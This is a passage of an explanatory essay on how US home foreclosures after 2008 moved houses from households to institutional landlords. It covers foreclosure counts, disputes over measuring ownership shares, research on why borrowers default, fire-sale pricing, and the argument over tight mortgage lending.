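# Crisis fire sales and the transfer of household assets to institutional owners

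## What happened to American homes after 2008

A forced sale happens when an owner sells, or a lender forces the sale, because the household can no longer cover its debt or living costs. It becomes a fire sale when the price drops below the asset's normal value because the buyers who would usually pay most are also short of money. Homes are prone to both because most owners buy with borrowed money and repay it from their wages. When many households lose income at once, some must give up their houses, and people or firms that still have cash or credit buy them.

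After the financial crisis of 2007–2009, lenders foreclosed on millions of American homes. Some of the buyers were institutional owners, which are companies or funds that own large numbers of houses and rent them out. Such landlords had been rare before the crisis. It remains an open question what makes ownership move from households to companies in a crisis, and whether the same process could start again if enough people lost their incomes to artificial intelligence.

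### One house, from purchase to auction

In a hypothetical example, a family buys a house for $250,000 in 2006, using $25,000 of its own money and a $225,000 30-year mortgage. The mortgage is a loan that lets the lender take and sell the house if the payments stop. At 6.5 percent interest, the family pays about $1,420 a month before taxes and insurance. Its home equity, the market value of the house minus the debt secured on it, starts at $25,000.

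Four years later the family has paid the loan down to about $214,000. Suppose local prices have dropped by a quarter. The house is now worth $187,500, so the family has negative equity of $26,500, which is known in the trade as being "underwater". At first this changes nothing, and the family stays in the house and makes the same payments. Then one of the two earners loses a job. With positive equity, the couple could sell the house, repay the lender and keep the difference. Because they are underwater, they would have to find $26,500 plus the agent's commission to sell, at a time when they have the least money.

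*Rental Housing* (2024), by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), the auditing agency of Congress, describes what happens when a homeowner stops paying the mortgage. The loan is delinquent from the first missed due date and goes into default then or after a grace period, depending on state law. The servicer, the company that collects the payments, may offer forbearance (a pause or reduction in payments that the borrower makes up later) or a loan modification, which permanently lowers the payment or the debt. Federal rules require servicers to tell borrowers about such options where they exist, but do not require them to offer any. If nothing works, the servicer starts foreclosure, the legal process by which the lender takes and sells the home, often at a public auction. Most buyers at the auctions after the crisis paid cash, which put families who needed a mortgage at a disadvantage.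 If no outsider buys the home, the lender keeps it as a bank-owned home, or REO ("real estate owned"), and tries again later to sell it through an estate agent or its own website.

What the foreclosure does to the homeownership rate depends on who ends up with the house. The rate is the share of households that own the home they live in: 87.0 million out of 133.8 million, or 65.0 percent, in the U.S. Census Bureau's *Quarterly Residential Vacancies and Homeownership, Second Quarter 2026* (2026). If a renting family buys the foreclosed house and moves in while the old owners rent elsewhere, the number of owners stays where it was. If a landlord buys it, the country has one owning household fewer. A wave of foreclosures therefore need not lower the rate by itself. (Nor is the rate a share of people, since a grown child in a parent's house belongs to an owning household. CBS News' *New Fed research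 suggests far fewer Americans own homes than widely believed* (2026) gives a Minneapolis Fed estimate that only about 53 percent of Americans own homes.)

Some of the landlords who bid were real estate investment trusts, or REITs. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Institutional Investors and Single-Family Housing* (2026), a REIT is a company that owns property and avoids corporate tax by passing at least 90 percent of its taxable income to shareholders. It can also raise money from stock and bond markets, while a family has its savings and whatever a bank will lend.

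### The size of the crisis

House prices fell by a little more than a quarter between their 2006 peak and early 2012 on the S&P Case-Shiller national index, before adjusting for inflation. That was enough to wipe out the equity of anyone who had bought near the peak with a 20 percent down payment.

Foreclosures rose as home prices fell and remained high after prices stopped falling. *CoreLogic* (Calculated Risk, 2017), a post on an economics blog, tabulates yearly foreclosure counts from the property-data firm of the same name. Lenders completed between 183,000 and 294,000 foreclosures a year from 2000 to 2005. The counts for later years were as follows.

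| Year | Completed foreclosures | Year | Completed foreclosures |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2006 | 383,037 | 2012 | 853,358 |
| 2007 | 592,622 | 2013 | 679,923 |
| 2008 | 983,881 | 2014 | 608,321 |
| 2009 | 1,035,033 | 2015 | 506,609 |
| 2010 | 1,178,234 | 2016 | 385,748 |
| 2011 | 958,957 | | |

Lenders foreclosed on nearly 7.8 million homes from 2007 through 2016, by CoreLogic's count. Completed foreclosures peaked at about 120,000 in September 2010 and had fallen to about 22,000 a month by early 2017. CoreLogic's totals appear reliable, at least for the first half of the crisis. It counted 3.79 million foreclosures from 2007 through 2010, and GAO cites a separate estimate, based on credit reports and another firm's foreclosure records, that 3.8 million households lost their homes in those years. By 2017, Nevada and Florida had improved significantly, while New Jersey and New York were still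 working through their foreclosure cases.

The homeownership rate peaked at 69.2 percent in 2004, according to the National Association of Home Builders' *Homeownership Rate Inches Up* (2025). It fell to a low of 62.9 percent in the second quarter of 2016. Seasonal adjustment raises both figures by 0.2 points, so the drop is still 6.3 points. By the second quarter of 2026 the rate had recovered a third of that loss, reaching 65.0 percent. *Rental market loosens while homeownership holds steady*, by the trade journalist Liezel Once (2026), described ownership as flat after the next release, in late October.

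Foreclosures account for only part of the 6.3-point fall in the homeownership rate. Lenders completed about 6.7 million foreclosures from 2006 through 2013, but the number of owner-occupied homes fell by only an estimated 1.2 million over the same years, on GAO's figures. Other households must have bought many of the foreclosed houses to live in, builders went on selling some new ones, and some of the foreclosed homes had presumably been rented out already. Much of the fall in the rate came from households that rented when they might earlier have bought. Stricter lending kept some of them from buying. The average credit score on a new mortgage was 719 in 2007 and has stayed above 750 since 2012.

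### Who owned rental houses, then and now

Before the crisis, investors owned about 10 million single-family rentals (houses, not apartments, rented to tenants), according to an academic estimate cited by GAO. Most of these investors had ten units or fewer. Large investors stayed away because it cost too much to buy houses one by one and look after them across a whole region. As late as the end of 2011, no investor owned more than 1,000.

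Cheap foreclosed houses and better access to financing gave the new institutional owners their start. By 2015 they held between 170,000 and 300,000 houses. Even if all of these had come out of foreclosure, they would have made up only 2 to 4 percent of the homes that lenders had taken since 2007. By June 2022, 32 investors owned more than 1,000 houses each and nearly 450,000 in total.

Large investors' national share of houses is also small today. The United States has about 91.2 million occupied houses, and owners lived in 84 percent of them in 2024, much as in 2010, according to the Congressional Research Service. Investors with more than 1,000 homes held about 3 percent of *rental* houses in 2022. *Institutional Investment in Single-Family Housing* (Kahlenberg and Mortimer, 2026) puts their share of *all* houses at less than 1 percent. The paper argues against bans on institutional buying,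 but the counts support its figure, since these investors own about 450,000 of the 91.2 million houses, or about half of one percent.

Large investors' holdings are concentrated in a few metropolitan areas. Investors with more than 1,000 homes owned about 25 percent of rental houses in metropolitan Atlanta in 2022, 21 percent in Jacksonville and 18 percent in Charlotte. GAO warns that these percentages may be too high, because the count of investors' houses includes vacant ones and the count of all rental houses does not. A second study, GAO's *Rental Housing* (2026), used different property records and a higher cutoff of 5,000 homes, and still found 21 percent for Jacksonville in 2022 and 22 percent in 2024. The same Jacksonville houses made up 6 percent of all rental homes there, including apartments, and 3 percent of all houses. Holdings are also concentrated within metropolitan areas.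 In four of the six areas that GAO examined, five zip codes contained roughly 30 to 50 percent of the investors' houses.

### Why the counts differ

Figures in the public debate over institutional ownership range from under 1 percent to more than a quarter, often for what sounds like the same thing. No law or convention defines how many houses an owner must have to count as "institutional", so each bill in Congress has had to set its own threshold.

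With a cutoff of 1,000 homes, large owners hold the 3 percent of rental houses already mentioned. With a cutoff of 350, the one used in the 21st Century ROAD to Housing Act, their share is about 5 percent, according to a John Burns Research & Consulting estimate reported by the Congressional Research Service. The act, which limits further purchases by such owners, became law in July 2026, as Senator Raphael Warnock's *NOW LAW* (2026) announced. An earlier Senate bill would have withdrawn tax breaks from anyone with 50 or more houses, according to *Single-Family REITs and Local Housing Markets* (Giacoletti, Heimer and colleagues, 2025). The published estimates do not use a cutoff of 50, so the share held by those owners can only be given as a range. In the Census Bureau's 2024 survey of landlords, three-quarters of rental houses belonged to owners with ten or fewer, under 2 percent to owners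 with more than 100, and nearly 10 percent to owners who did not answer. That leaves around 13 percent for owners with 11 to 100. A 50-home rule would therefore have covered between about 2 and 15 percent of rental houses, or more if the owners who did not answer are large.

The Census survey finds a smaller share held by owners of more than 100 homes than John Burns finds for owners of more than 350. A lower threshold should give a larger share, so both can't be right about the same houses. The method matters at least as much as the cutoff. The survey samples properties, and the person who fills in the form may be a manager who doesn't know what else the owner holds. In property records, a large landlord's houses may be spread over many subsidiaries. The Urban Institute, a research group in Washington, linked such subsidiaries to their parents and counted 574,000 houses in June 2022 for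 owners of at least 100. *Who Really Owns The U.S. Housing Market?* (Rutgers Bloustein School, 2024) compares that figure with GAO's 450,000. EconoFact's *Fact Check* puts the 574,000 at 3.8 percent of rental houses.

An even broader measure counts every owner that is legally a company. Using it in about 500 counties, the Lincoln Institute of Land Policy found that corporations own 8.9 percent of residential parcels, and more than 20 percent in St. Louis, as McGeehan (2025) reports in *New "Who Owns America" Report Maps Corporate Ownership of Residential Land*. But the definition covers any formal business entity, including a company that exists to hold one property, according to Sequeira, in *Corporate investment in residential housing continue to rise nationally*. Many of these companies belong to ordinary people, so the 8.9 percent figure is of little use for tracking institutional owners.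 Kestelman, Diamond and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Methodology for Measuring Rental Property Ownership in the United States*, followed chains of ownership through tax and business records in 11 metropolitan areas. In their sample, which includes apartments, private individuals owned about 61 percent of rental units in their own names and another 7.6 percent through companies. They also found that the usual shortcut of grouping properties by the owner's mailing address splits up some landlords and merges others who only share an accountant.

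| Who counts | Share | Share of what | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any company, even with one property | 8.9% | Residential parcels, about 500 counties | McGeehan |
| Owners of 50 or more | Roughly 2–15% | Rental houses, 2024 | Bracketed from Census survey figures in Congressional Research Service |
| Owners of more than 100 | Under 2% | Rental houses, 2024 | Congressional Research Service |
| Owners of more than 100 | 3.8% | Rental houses | EconoFact |
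| Owners of more than 350 | About 5% | Rental houses, 2026 estimate | Congressional Research Service |
| Owners of more than 1,000 | About 3% | Rental houses, 2022 | GAO |
| Owners of 1,000 or more | Under 1% | All houses | Kahlenberg and Mortimer |

Even careful writers confuse the last two rows. GAO's *Congress Curbs Institutional Investors' Ownership of Single-family Homes* (2026), a post on the agency's blog, gives the 3 percent as a share of single-family homes, but the agency's report gives it as a share of single-family rentals. The error overstates institutional owners' share of single-family homes by a factor of about six.

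The "quarter of homes" that politicians quote is the share of recent purchases made by investors of every size, as Doody and Turek (2026) point out in *Are investors buying more than a quarter of U.S. single-family homes?*, and it is a poor guide to who owns the existing stock. Investors bought 25.6 percent of the houses sold in one recent quarter, according to BatchData's *United States Investor Pulse Report (2026-Q1)* (2026). Landlords with ten or fewer properties made 163,967 of those purchases, while institutions with 1,000 or more made 3,766, or about half a percent of all sales. Cotality put the largest buyers at 3 percent of purchases in December 2025. By either figure, the largest buyers take few of the houses that come to market in an ordinary year, when most sellers can wait for a better offer and most bidders can get a mortgage.

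## How lost income turns into a forced sale

A household that loses a wage rarely loses its home at once. For the first few months it lives on unemployment benefits, savings and any other earner's income. Some owners cash in a retirement account or take a second job, and many fall behind on other debts. If the lost wage doesn't come back, they start to miss mortgage payments, and unless the servicer offers relief, foreclosure follows.

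Most households that default have little to fall back on. *Why Do Borrowers Default on Mortgages?* (Ganong and Noel, 2023) studied JPMorgan Chase customers who fell three payments behind. Six months earlier, these customers had on average $1,500 to $1,800 in the bank, and their mortgages cost $1,100 to $1,400 a month. Some may have had savings elsewhere, but the bank balance would have covered little more than one payment.

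Borrowers often fall behind for several reasons at once. *What Triggers Mortgage Default?* (Low, 2022) used a federal survey of about 1,400 borrowers who had fallen at least 90 days behind, mostly between 2014 and 2018. Of those who reported trouble paying, 72 percent named at least two causes, and nearly two-thirds named unexpected expenses. Illness, disability or a death in the household contributed to slightly more foreclosures than job loss did.

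### When a sale pays off the loan

An owner who has run out of cash and cannot catch up has to sell or default. A sale pays off the loan if

price − selling costs ≥ debt.

The debt includes every loan secured on the house, plus missed payments and late fees. If the sale brings in less than that, the owner must pay the difference in cash, persuade the lender to accept less than the full debt (a "short sale"), or default. Low treats owners as "effectively" underwater once their debt exceeds 90 percent of the home's value, which allows about 10 percent for the agent's commission and other selling costs.

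Three hypothetical households live on the same street as the family whose $250,000 house fell in value to $187,500. They differ only in how much they owe. Their houses are all worth the same, and selling one costs 10 percent of the price. Each household has $8,000 in savings and loses the same wage, which leaves it $1,500 a month short of its bills, including the mortgage.

| | Large equity | Thin equity | Negative equity |
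|---|---|---|---|
| Price | $187,500 | $187,500 | $187,500 |
| Selling costs | $18,750 | $18,750 | $18,750 |
| Debt | $100,000 | $175,000 | $214,000 |
| Home equity | $87,500 | $12,500 | −$26,500 |
| Cash left after a sale | $68,750 | −$6,250 | −$45,250 |

The household with large equity sells, repays the lender and keeps $68,750. It might have preferred to borrow against the house while waiting for a new job, but Ganong and Noel point out that this is hard and sometimes impossible for people without work. If the household then rents, it has given up ownership because it lost a wage, just as a family in foreclosure does. But no lender has filed anything and the deed looks like that of any other sale, so CoreLogic's foreclosure counts don't include such households.

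The household with thin equity has a home worth $12,500 more than its mortgage, but a sale would leave it $6,250 short. It can cover the shortfall from savings if it sells within about a month, but few houses sell that fast. After two months, its savings are down to $5,000. Waiting for another job is reasonable, but it uses up the savings the household needs to sell. Once the household misses payments, its debt grows as well.

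The family from the earlier example has negative equity. It would need $45,250 to sell its home, more than five times the savings it had when the wage stopped. It can keep paying its mortgage for about five months. After that it defaults, unless one of the adults finds work or the lender agrees to lower the payments or take a loss.

Owners who could sell don't always do so before foreclosure. Low found that only 52 percent of owners who went through foreclosure in 2015–2017 were effectively underwater. Counting everyone who reported a disaster at a property they owned raised the figure to 57 percent. So more than four in ten probably had enough equity to sell and repay the loan, and lost that equity. This is partly because a sale takes time. In Low's model in *Mortgage Default with Positive Equity*, owners who have fallen behind can repay what they have missed, or put the house up for sale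 and cut the price until someone buys. They lose the house only if both fail. In *Psychic Moving Costs and Mortgage Default with Positive Equity*, Low adds that many people badly want to stay. They miss payments hoping that their income will recover before the lender acts, and some lose the house because it doesn't.

### Why owners stop paying

By early 2010, 11.2 million American owners were underwater, nearly one in four of those with a mortgage, according to CoreLogic figures in the Los Angeles Times' *What kind of homeowners choose to default?* (2010). In Las Vegas the share was 75 percent. Many economists feared *strategic default*, in which underwater owners who can afford their payments stop making them because they owe more than the home is worth.

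According to the *double-trigger* account, a household defaults when it has both negative equity and an income shock or some other blow to its finances. The lost income leaves it unable to make its mortgage payments, and it can't repay the loan by selling because it owes more than the home is worth.

Far fewer owners walk away than the strategic account would suggest. In *Negative Equity and Foreclosure*, Foote, Gerardi and Willen (2008) looked at more than 100,000 Massachusetts homeowners who were underwater in the early 1990s and found that fewer than 10 percent eventually lost their homes to foreclosure. Owners may keep paying partly because prices could recover, and they would miss the gain if they left. But models that took this into account still predicted far too many defaults. To match the real numbers, economists had to assume that defaulting harms a household enormously, in some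 models as much as losing a quarter or more of its lifetime consumption.

*Is There a Puzzle in Underwater Mortgage Default?* (Loewenstein, Willen and colleagues, 2025) offers a simpler explanation for why more underwater borrowers don't default. People who leave a house have to live somewhere else, and rents stayed roughly flat in the crash while house prices fell. Earlier models let rents fall with prices, which made leaving look much more attractive than it was. With steady rents, the paper's model needs a personal cost of default of only 0.7 percent of lifetime consumption. Among actual borrowers who were 90 days behind, the probability of foreclosure was 1.5 percentage points higher where rent growth since the start of the loan was 8.5 points lower.

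Still, none of this explains why the owners who defaulted did so. Mortgage records contain the debt and an estimate of the home's value, but usually not the borrower's current income. Ganong and Noel addressed this gap by using records from Chase, which serviced many customers' mortgages and also held their checking accounts. The linked data cover 3.2 million mortgages between 2007 and 2015, and the main analysis uses about 139,000 defaults, defined as borrowers falling three payments behind.

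Bank records don't capture every misfortune either, so Ganong and Noel used owners with positive equity, who have no strategic reason to default, as a comparison group. If these owners stop paying, something else must have gone wrong, and the fall in their incomes shows how that trouble appears in bank records. If underwater defaulters' incomes fell as much, they were probably in the same kind of trouble. If their incomes changed no more than those of underwater borrowers in general, they were probably defaulting by choice.

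In the months around default, the monthly income of owners with equity was down by 92.8 percent of a mortgage payment from about a year earlier. For underwater defaulters the fall was 87.1 percent of a payment, and for all underwater borrowers it was 0.9 percent. The share of underwater defaults that required a "life event", such as a job loss, is therefore

(87.1 − 0.9) / (92.8 − 0.9) = 94 percent.

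That leaves 6 percent for purely strategic default. To divide the other 94 percent, Ganong and Noel estimated how many defaults negative equity causes, using the fact that house prices swing much more in some regions than in others. They concluded that 24 percent of underwater defaults were double-trigger cases, which needed both the life event and the negative equity. The remaining 70 percent were what they call *cash-flow* defaults, in which the life event would have made the owners miss payments even if they had had equity. By these estimates, eliminating negative equity would have prevented 30 percent of underwater defaults, and eliminating life events would have prevented 94 percent.

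Strategic defaults were a small share of all defaults in every year from 2008 to 2015. The share was higher, at 11–13 percent, among borrowers who owed more than twice their home's value, but these borrowers made up only 0.5 percent of defaulters.

The 70 percent figure leaves room for the double trigger because it describes missed payments, and most borrowers who miss three payments never reach a completed foreclosure. Equity matters more in determining which of them do. Low calculates from the estimates of Foote and colleagues that owners whose debt is 120 percent of the home's value are about five times as likely to lose it to foreclosure as those at 80 percent. Lost income mostly determines who falls behind, and equity then strongly affects who can sell to avoid foreclosure. Job losses from any cause, including AI, could therefore lead to missed payments without a fall in house prices,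 but more of the owners would then sell, like the household with large equity.

Other researchers have found much more strategic default. Ganong and Noel say earlier estimates ranged from 30 to 70 percent of defaults in the crisis. In *Can't Pay or Won't Pay?*, Gerardi, Herkenhoff and colleagues (2018) used a national household survey and classed 38 percent of defaulters as strategic because they appeared to have enough income to pay the mortgage without cutting their spending from the year before. Even so, ability to pay had the largest effects in their study. A job loss raised the likelihood of default as much as a 35 percent fall in equity did.

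The two teams disagree mainly about how to read similar evidence. In both sets of data, more than a third of defaults came without a visible fall in income. Gerardi and colleagues took this as a sign that borrowers had chosen to default, while Ganong and Noel took it as a sign that the data were incomplete. The Chase records support the second reading, because about a third of defaulters *with* equity also had rising incomes in their accounts, and they had no reason to default strategically. Low's survey supports it too, because it covered expenses as well as income. Of the defaulters, 92 percent said they had had concerns or difficulties about paying, and nearly all of these named a specific cause, such as a divorce, a medical problem or a large bill. Low estimates that about 4 percent of defaults were strategic. People may be reluctant to admit that they walked away from a debt, but their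 credit records also support this reading. Among underwater defaulters, 86 percent had also fallen badly behind on some other debt, compared with 88 percent of those with equity. However, Low's borrowers defaulted after the worst of the crisis, so the evidence against strategic default during the crisis years comes mainly from the Chase records.

*Default Option Exercise over the Financial Crisis and beyond* gives negative equity a larger role. It reports that borrowers became more sensitive to negative equity during the crisis, which contributed to the rise in defaults. The evidence comes from individual loan histories. Such records usually lack borrowers' current incomes, and if these do too, part of the effect could come from job losses in the places where prices fell most. The paper also suggests that some borrowers defaulted to qualify for a loan modification. Ganong and Noel count this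 motive as a life event because an owner with equity might also default for that reason. Their 6 percent figure therefore excludes at least one kind of calculated default.

### Why former owners stay out of the market

A household that has lost its home may find new work within a year, but it will usually wait much longer for another mortgage. The Federal Reserve Bank of New York's *How Are They Now?* (Liberty Street Economics, 2024) follows people whose credit reports first showed a foreclosure in 2008. Their credit scores had fallen by about 150 points on average, to below 500, before the foreclosure appeared on the report. Missed payments caused most of the damage, and the foreclosure entry lowered the score only a little further. But the entry can stay on the report for up to seven years, where any lender can see it.

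By 2023, the foreclosures had long since dropped off credit reports, but only 36.3 percent of the people who had gone through one had a mortgage, compared with 51.1 percent of people who had a mortgage in 2008 and never went through foreclosure. The median credit score was 696 in the first group and 802 in the second. Part of the difference predated the foreclosures, because people who went through one tended to be younger, live in poorer areas and have weaker credit. The New York Fed economists therefore also compared them with borrowers of similar age, location and credit history who had kept their homes. The gap in credit scores shrank but did not close, and younger borrowers who had gone through foreclosure were still less likely to own a home than their peers. These figures count mortgages, so they exclude anyone who owns a home outright. They also count a foreclosure from the start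 of the process, so some people in the foreclosure group may never have lost their homes.

*Debt Relief and Slow Recovery* (Piskorski and Seru, 2018) followed millions of consumers from 2007 to 2017. Only a quarter of the households that went through foreclosure became homeowners again in that time, and those that did took four years on average.

Damaged credit explains only part of this. *Does Homeownership Matter?* (Artigue, Bayer and colleagues, 2025) compares borrowers who were seriously behind between 2008 and 2010 and received a loan modification with similar borrowers who did not. Modification opened a gap of 36 percentage points in the share who kept their homes, and half of that gap remained in 2022. Yet *The Risks and Rewards of Homeownership* (Bayer, Ferreira and Ross, 2025) reports that the two groups' credit scores fell and recovered almost in step, rising from about 565 in 2010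 to about 690 in 2022. A bad score did less harm to people who still had a house, because they didn't need a new loan to stay in it. Those who had lost theirs had to qualify for a new mortgage to buy again, when the average score on new mortgages was above 750. They also needed a new down payment. Buyers who later fell seriously behind had put down $43,000 on average, and those who lost their homes lost that money too.

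*Leaving Households Behind* (Lambie-Hanson, Li and Slonkosky, 2018) reports that borrowers must wait at least three to five years after a foreclosure to qualify for a new mortgage. A family that lost its home when foreclosures peaked in September 2010 therefore could not get one until late 2013 at the earliest, more than a year after prices had reached their low. Lambie-Hanson and colleagues argue that the absence of these buyers, together with stricter lending to everyone else, gave companies with better access to money their chance to buy.

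## Why distressed homes sell cheaply, and who can bid

Families who want to live in an ordinary house will normally pay the most for it. In a crisis, many of them have lost a wage, have a foreclosure on their credit report, or can't move because they owe more on their current house than it is worth. Economists developed a general theory of this problem well before the housing crash, mostly by thinking about companies.

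When a slump in travel forces an airline to sell planes to pay its debts, other airlines could put the planes to the best use, but the slump has left them short of money too, and some are also selling planes. An outsider buys instead, and pays less because it knows less about running planes. Shleifer and Vishny (2011), in *Fire Sales in Finance and Macroeconomics*, call this "a forced sale of an asset at a dislocated price", an idea they first proposed in 1992. The seller's losses are large when its rivals are in trouble too, since a well-funded rival would pay close to the normal price even in a hurried sale. Lenders who expect such losses will lend less against these assets.

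### When cash sets the price

The economists Franklin Allen and Douglas Gale gave a simple rule for prices in such a market, known as "cash-in-the-market" pricing:

price = the smaller of (normal value) and (buyers' cash ÷ units for sale).

Suppose a town has 100 houses for sale, each normally worth $200,000. Its buyers have $2.5 million in savings, and lenders require 10 percent down, so they can spend $25 million in total. That is $250,000 a house, but nobody pays more than the normal value, so the price is $200,000. If lenders start requiring 20 percent down, the same savings support only $12.5 million of purchases, and the price drops to $125,000. Another 25 forced sales lower it to $100,000, even though the houses themselves haven't changed.

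Real markets don't follow this rule exactly, because some sellers can wait and a family buys only one house, however cheap a second would be. The rule also leaves out buyers from outside the town. Any of them with $100,000 in cash can now buy a house that would normally cost $200,000, and if enough of them come, the price recovers.

### How large the discount is

In *Forced Sales and House Prices* (2011), Campbell, Giglio and Pathak measured the discount using 1.8 million home sales in Massachusetts from 1987 to early 2009, a period with two waves of foreclosures. They compared forced sales with other sales in the same neighborhood and year, allowing for differences in size, age and number of rooms. Foreclosed homes sold for 27 percent less on average. Their estimates imply a 23 percent discount for single-family houses alone. Homes sold within three years of an owner's death or bankruptcy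 went for only 3 to 7 percent less.

Distressed homes sell cheaply partly because of how lenders sell them. The opening bid at a Massachusetts foreclosure auction is typically the loan balance plus penalties, unpaid interest and legal costs. For the family with a $187,500 house and a $214,000 mortgage, bidding would start above $214,000, which nobody has a reason to pay. Bidders also usually need a $5,000 deposit and have no right to look inside. In 82 percent of the foreclosures that Campbell and colleagues studied, the auction failed and the lender took the house. The lender then had to maintain and guard an empty building until it found a buyer, which gave it a good reason to accept a low offer.

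Even sellers who are not in trouble can get a higher price by waiting longer. Campbell and colleagues cite Genesove and Mayer, who found that owners whose mortgage equaled the full value of the home held out for higher prices than owners who owed 80 percent. They got 4 percent more, but their homes took 15 percent longer to sell.

### Damage or a lack of buyers

Some of the 27 percent discount reflects damage. People who can't pay the mortgage rarely replace the roof, and empty houses attract vandals. Sales records don't show a house's condition, so a wrecked house and a sound one with the same number of rooms look identical in the data. Campbell and colleagues found larger foreclosure discounts on cheap houses in low-priced neighborhoods, and they suspect that vandalism, or the cost of preventing it, is one reason.

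Poor upkeep also affects the comparison groups. The discount after a death was larger for older sellers and almost disappeared for condominiums, where an association does much of the maintenance. This suggests that the discount reflects poor maintenance more than a rushed sale. Bankruptcy sales are a better measure of how much urgency lowers the price. Their discount was about 5 percent in the year after the filing, more than twice the discount on sales before it.

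Damage explains less well why the discount changes over time. Where forced sales' share of all sales was 10 points higher, the gap between forced and ordinary prices was about 6 points wider the following year. When the gap in a zip code was unusually wide, it later closed mainly because forced-sale prices rose, but the return of buyers wouldn't repair damaged homes. More foreclosures can also mean more empty streets and vandalism, so this evidence isn't conclusive either. Auctions that developers and banks used to sell homes quickly provide similar evidence. Campbell and colleagues cite discounts of up to 9 percent in Los Angeles during a boom and 9 to 21 percent in Dallas during a bust.

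Nobody has established precisely how much of the 27 percent discount comes from the shortage of buyers. The shortage probably accounts for a substantial part of it in a bad year and much less in a good one. The distinction matters to investors because a house bought 27 percent below the normal price is no bargain if the repairs cost as much as the discount.

### From one sale to a whole market

Foreclosures can also lower the prices of other homes. This effect is hard to measure because a factory closing, for example, could cause foreclosures and lower prices at the same time. Campbell and colleagues therefore compared foreclosures in the year before a nearby sale with those in the year after, which can't have affected the sale price. They also compared foreclosures within a tenth of a mile with those slightly farther away. A foreclosure about 90 yards away lowered a home's price by about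 1 percent. Without the later foreclosures as a check, the estimate would have been more than four times as large. Across whole zip codes, forced-sale prices were poor predictors of the prices of other homes.

A comparison between states gives a much bigger effect. Some states require lenders to go to court before foreclosing. Mian, Sufi and Trebbi (2015), in *Foreclosures, House Prices, and the Real Economy*, found that from 2007 to 2009 delinquent owners were twice as likely to face foreclosure in states without this requirement. The rate jumped at the state border, where one would expect the local economy to change only gradually. They used the legal difference to isolate the effect of foreclosures, and concluded that foreclosures caused a large fall in house prices, as well as in home building and consumer spending. This method works only if the court requirement affected prices solely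 through foreclosures.

Foreclosure rates in the two groups of states converged between 2011 and 2013. According to *Those Quick Foreclosures Had an Economic Cost*, a summary from the Chicago Booth business school, prices then rose faster in the states without the court requirement, and by 2012 the two groups had similar price changes over five years. The researchers consider the evidence on the recovery less conclusive. If it holds, quick foreclosures made the slump deeper but did not permanently lower prices. Families who had to sell at the bottom would still have missed the recovery, and the gains would have gone to their buyers.

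The 1 percent fall in neighbors' prices can understate the harm foreclosures do to the market as a whole. Guren and McQuade (2019), in *How Do Foreclosures Exacerbate Housing Downturns?*, point out that a comparison of nearby streets misses anything that lowers prices across the entire city. To estimate these wider effects, they built a model of the national market that starts with a burst bubble, which permanently lowers what people will pay for houses. Some owners go underwater, and those who also run out of money default. The lenders lose money and grant fewer mortgages. The former owners can't buy again for years, so each foreclosure adds a seller and removes a buyer. Buyers who still have credit become choosy, because they might find a cheap foreclosed house next month. Prices fall further, which puts more owners underwater.

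In the model, the burst bubble accounts for 52 percent of the fall in the price of homes that were not in foreclosure. The spiral accounts for the rest, with 22.6 percent from lenders' losses and 25.4 percent from there being fewer and choosier buyers. Guren and McQuade set the model up to match the national declines in prices and sales and the number of foreclosures, so its match with those figures is weak evidence that it is right. A better test is whether it reproduces the disproportionately bigger busts in cities with bigger booms, which they did not build in. It does, but only when it includes defaults. Las Vegas is an extreme case, where prices fell nearly 60 percent and bank-owned homes at one point made up 75 percent of sales. I would be wary of such precise percentages, but the mechanism fits both the small effect of foreclosures on neighboring homes and the large effect found by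 comparing states.

### Two bids for one house

A lender usually sets the most a family can pay for a house. A fund calculates its limit by dividing the annual rent left after expenses by its cost of capital, the annual return it must earn for its investors and lenders.

Imagine that both want the same house, which would rent for $1,400 a month, or $16,800 a year. Taxes, insurance, repairs, management and empty months would cost the fund $6,300, leaving $10,500. If it needs a return of 7 percent, it can pay

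$10,500 ÷ 0.07 = $150,000.

The family has $18,000 in savings. With 10 percent down, it can bid $180,000 by borrowing the other $162,000. At 5 percent interest over 30 years, the loan would cost about $870 a month before taxes, insurance and repairs, which the family can afford. It outbids the fund by $30,000.

| Situation | Family's limit | Fund's limit | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% down; fund needs 7% | $180,000 | $150,000 | Family |
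| 20% down; fund needs 7% | $90,000 | $150,000 | Fund |
| Family can't get a mortgage; fund needs 7% | $18,000 | $150,000 | Fund |
| 10% down; fund needs 5.5% | $180,000 | About $191,000 | Fund |

In the second and third rows, the fund wins because the bank no longer backs the family's bid; the fund has no more money or skill than before. In the last row the bank still lends, and the fund wins because its own money has become cheaper. A fund that expected rents to grow would also bid more. With growth of 1 percent a year, its limit would be $175,000, though the family would still win.

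The fund rarely has to pay its limit. If no family can bid and the town has more empty houses than cash buyers, the fund may buy the house for $110,000. It can then rent the house for $1,400 a month to the family that the bank turned down.

### Whether tight lending let institutions in

After 2008, lenders became much stricter and large landlords appeared. Erdmann (2024) makes the strongest version of the argument that stricter lending caused the rise of large landlords, in *Getting Corporate Money Out of Single-Family Homes Won't Help*, a policy brief for the Mercatus Center, a market-oriented research group at George Mason University. He opposes limits on institutional buyers. He argues that families with access to mortgages have always outbid landlords for houses, and that this is why companies owned so few of them between the Second World War and 2008.

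Erdmann's main evidence is a collapse in lending to people with middling credit. Before the crisis, borrowers with credit scores below 760 took out mortgages each quarter worth 2 to 3 percent of all owner-occupied housing. Their share of new mortgages fell by more than half between 2007 and 2009 and was still that low in 2023. The average score among all borrowers is a little above 700, so a limit near 760 excludes many ordinary people. At Fannie Mae, the government-backed company that buys mortgages from lenders, the average score on new loans barely changed during the boom but was about 40 points higher by 2009. Erdmann takes this as a sign that lenders did more than undo the excesses of the boom.

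Erdmann also looks at a zip code near Atlanta with average incomes of about $50,000. Houses there had never been expensive, at just under four times income, yet their prices fell by half. Rents in such neighborhoods did not fall, and he concludes that people still wanted to live there but could not borrow. Garriga, Gete and Hedlund (2020), in *Credit Supply Shocks and the Scarring Effects on Homeownership*, observe a similar pattern nationally. Homeownership fell in most metropolitan areas even though a large drop in prices should have made buying easier.

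This is suggestive, but the same facts have other explanations. Families who lose their homes need to rent, which would hold rents up even if banks were lending freely. Erdmann counts the loans that lenders made, and lending also falls when people have lost their jobs and don't apply.

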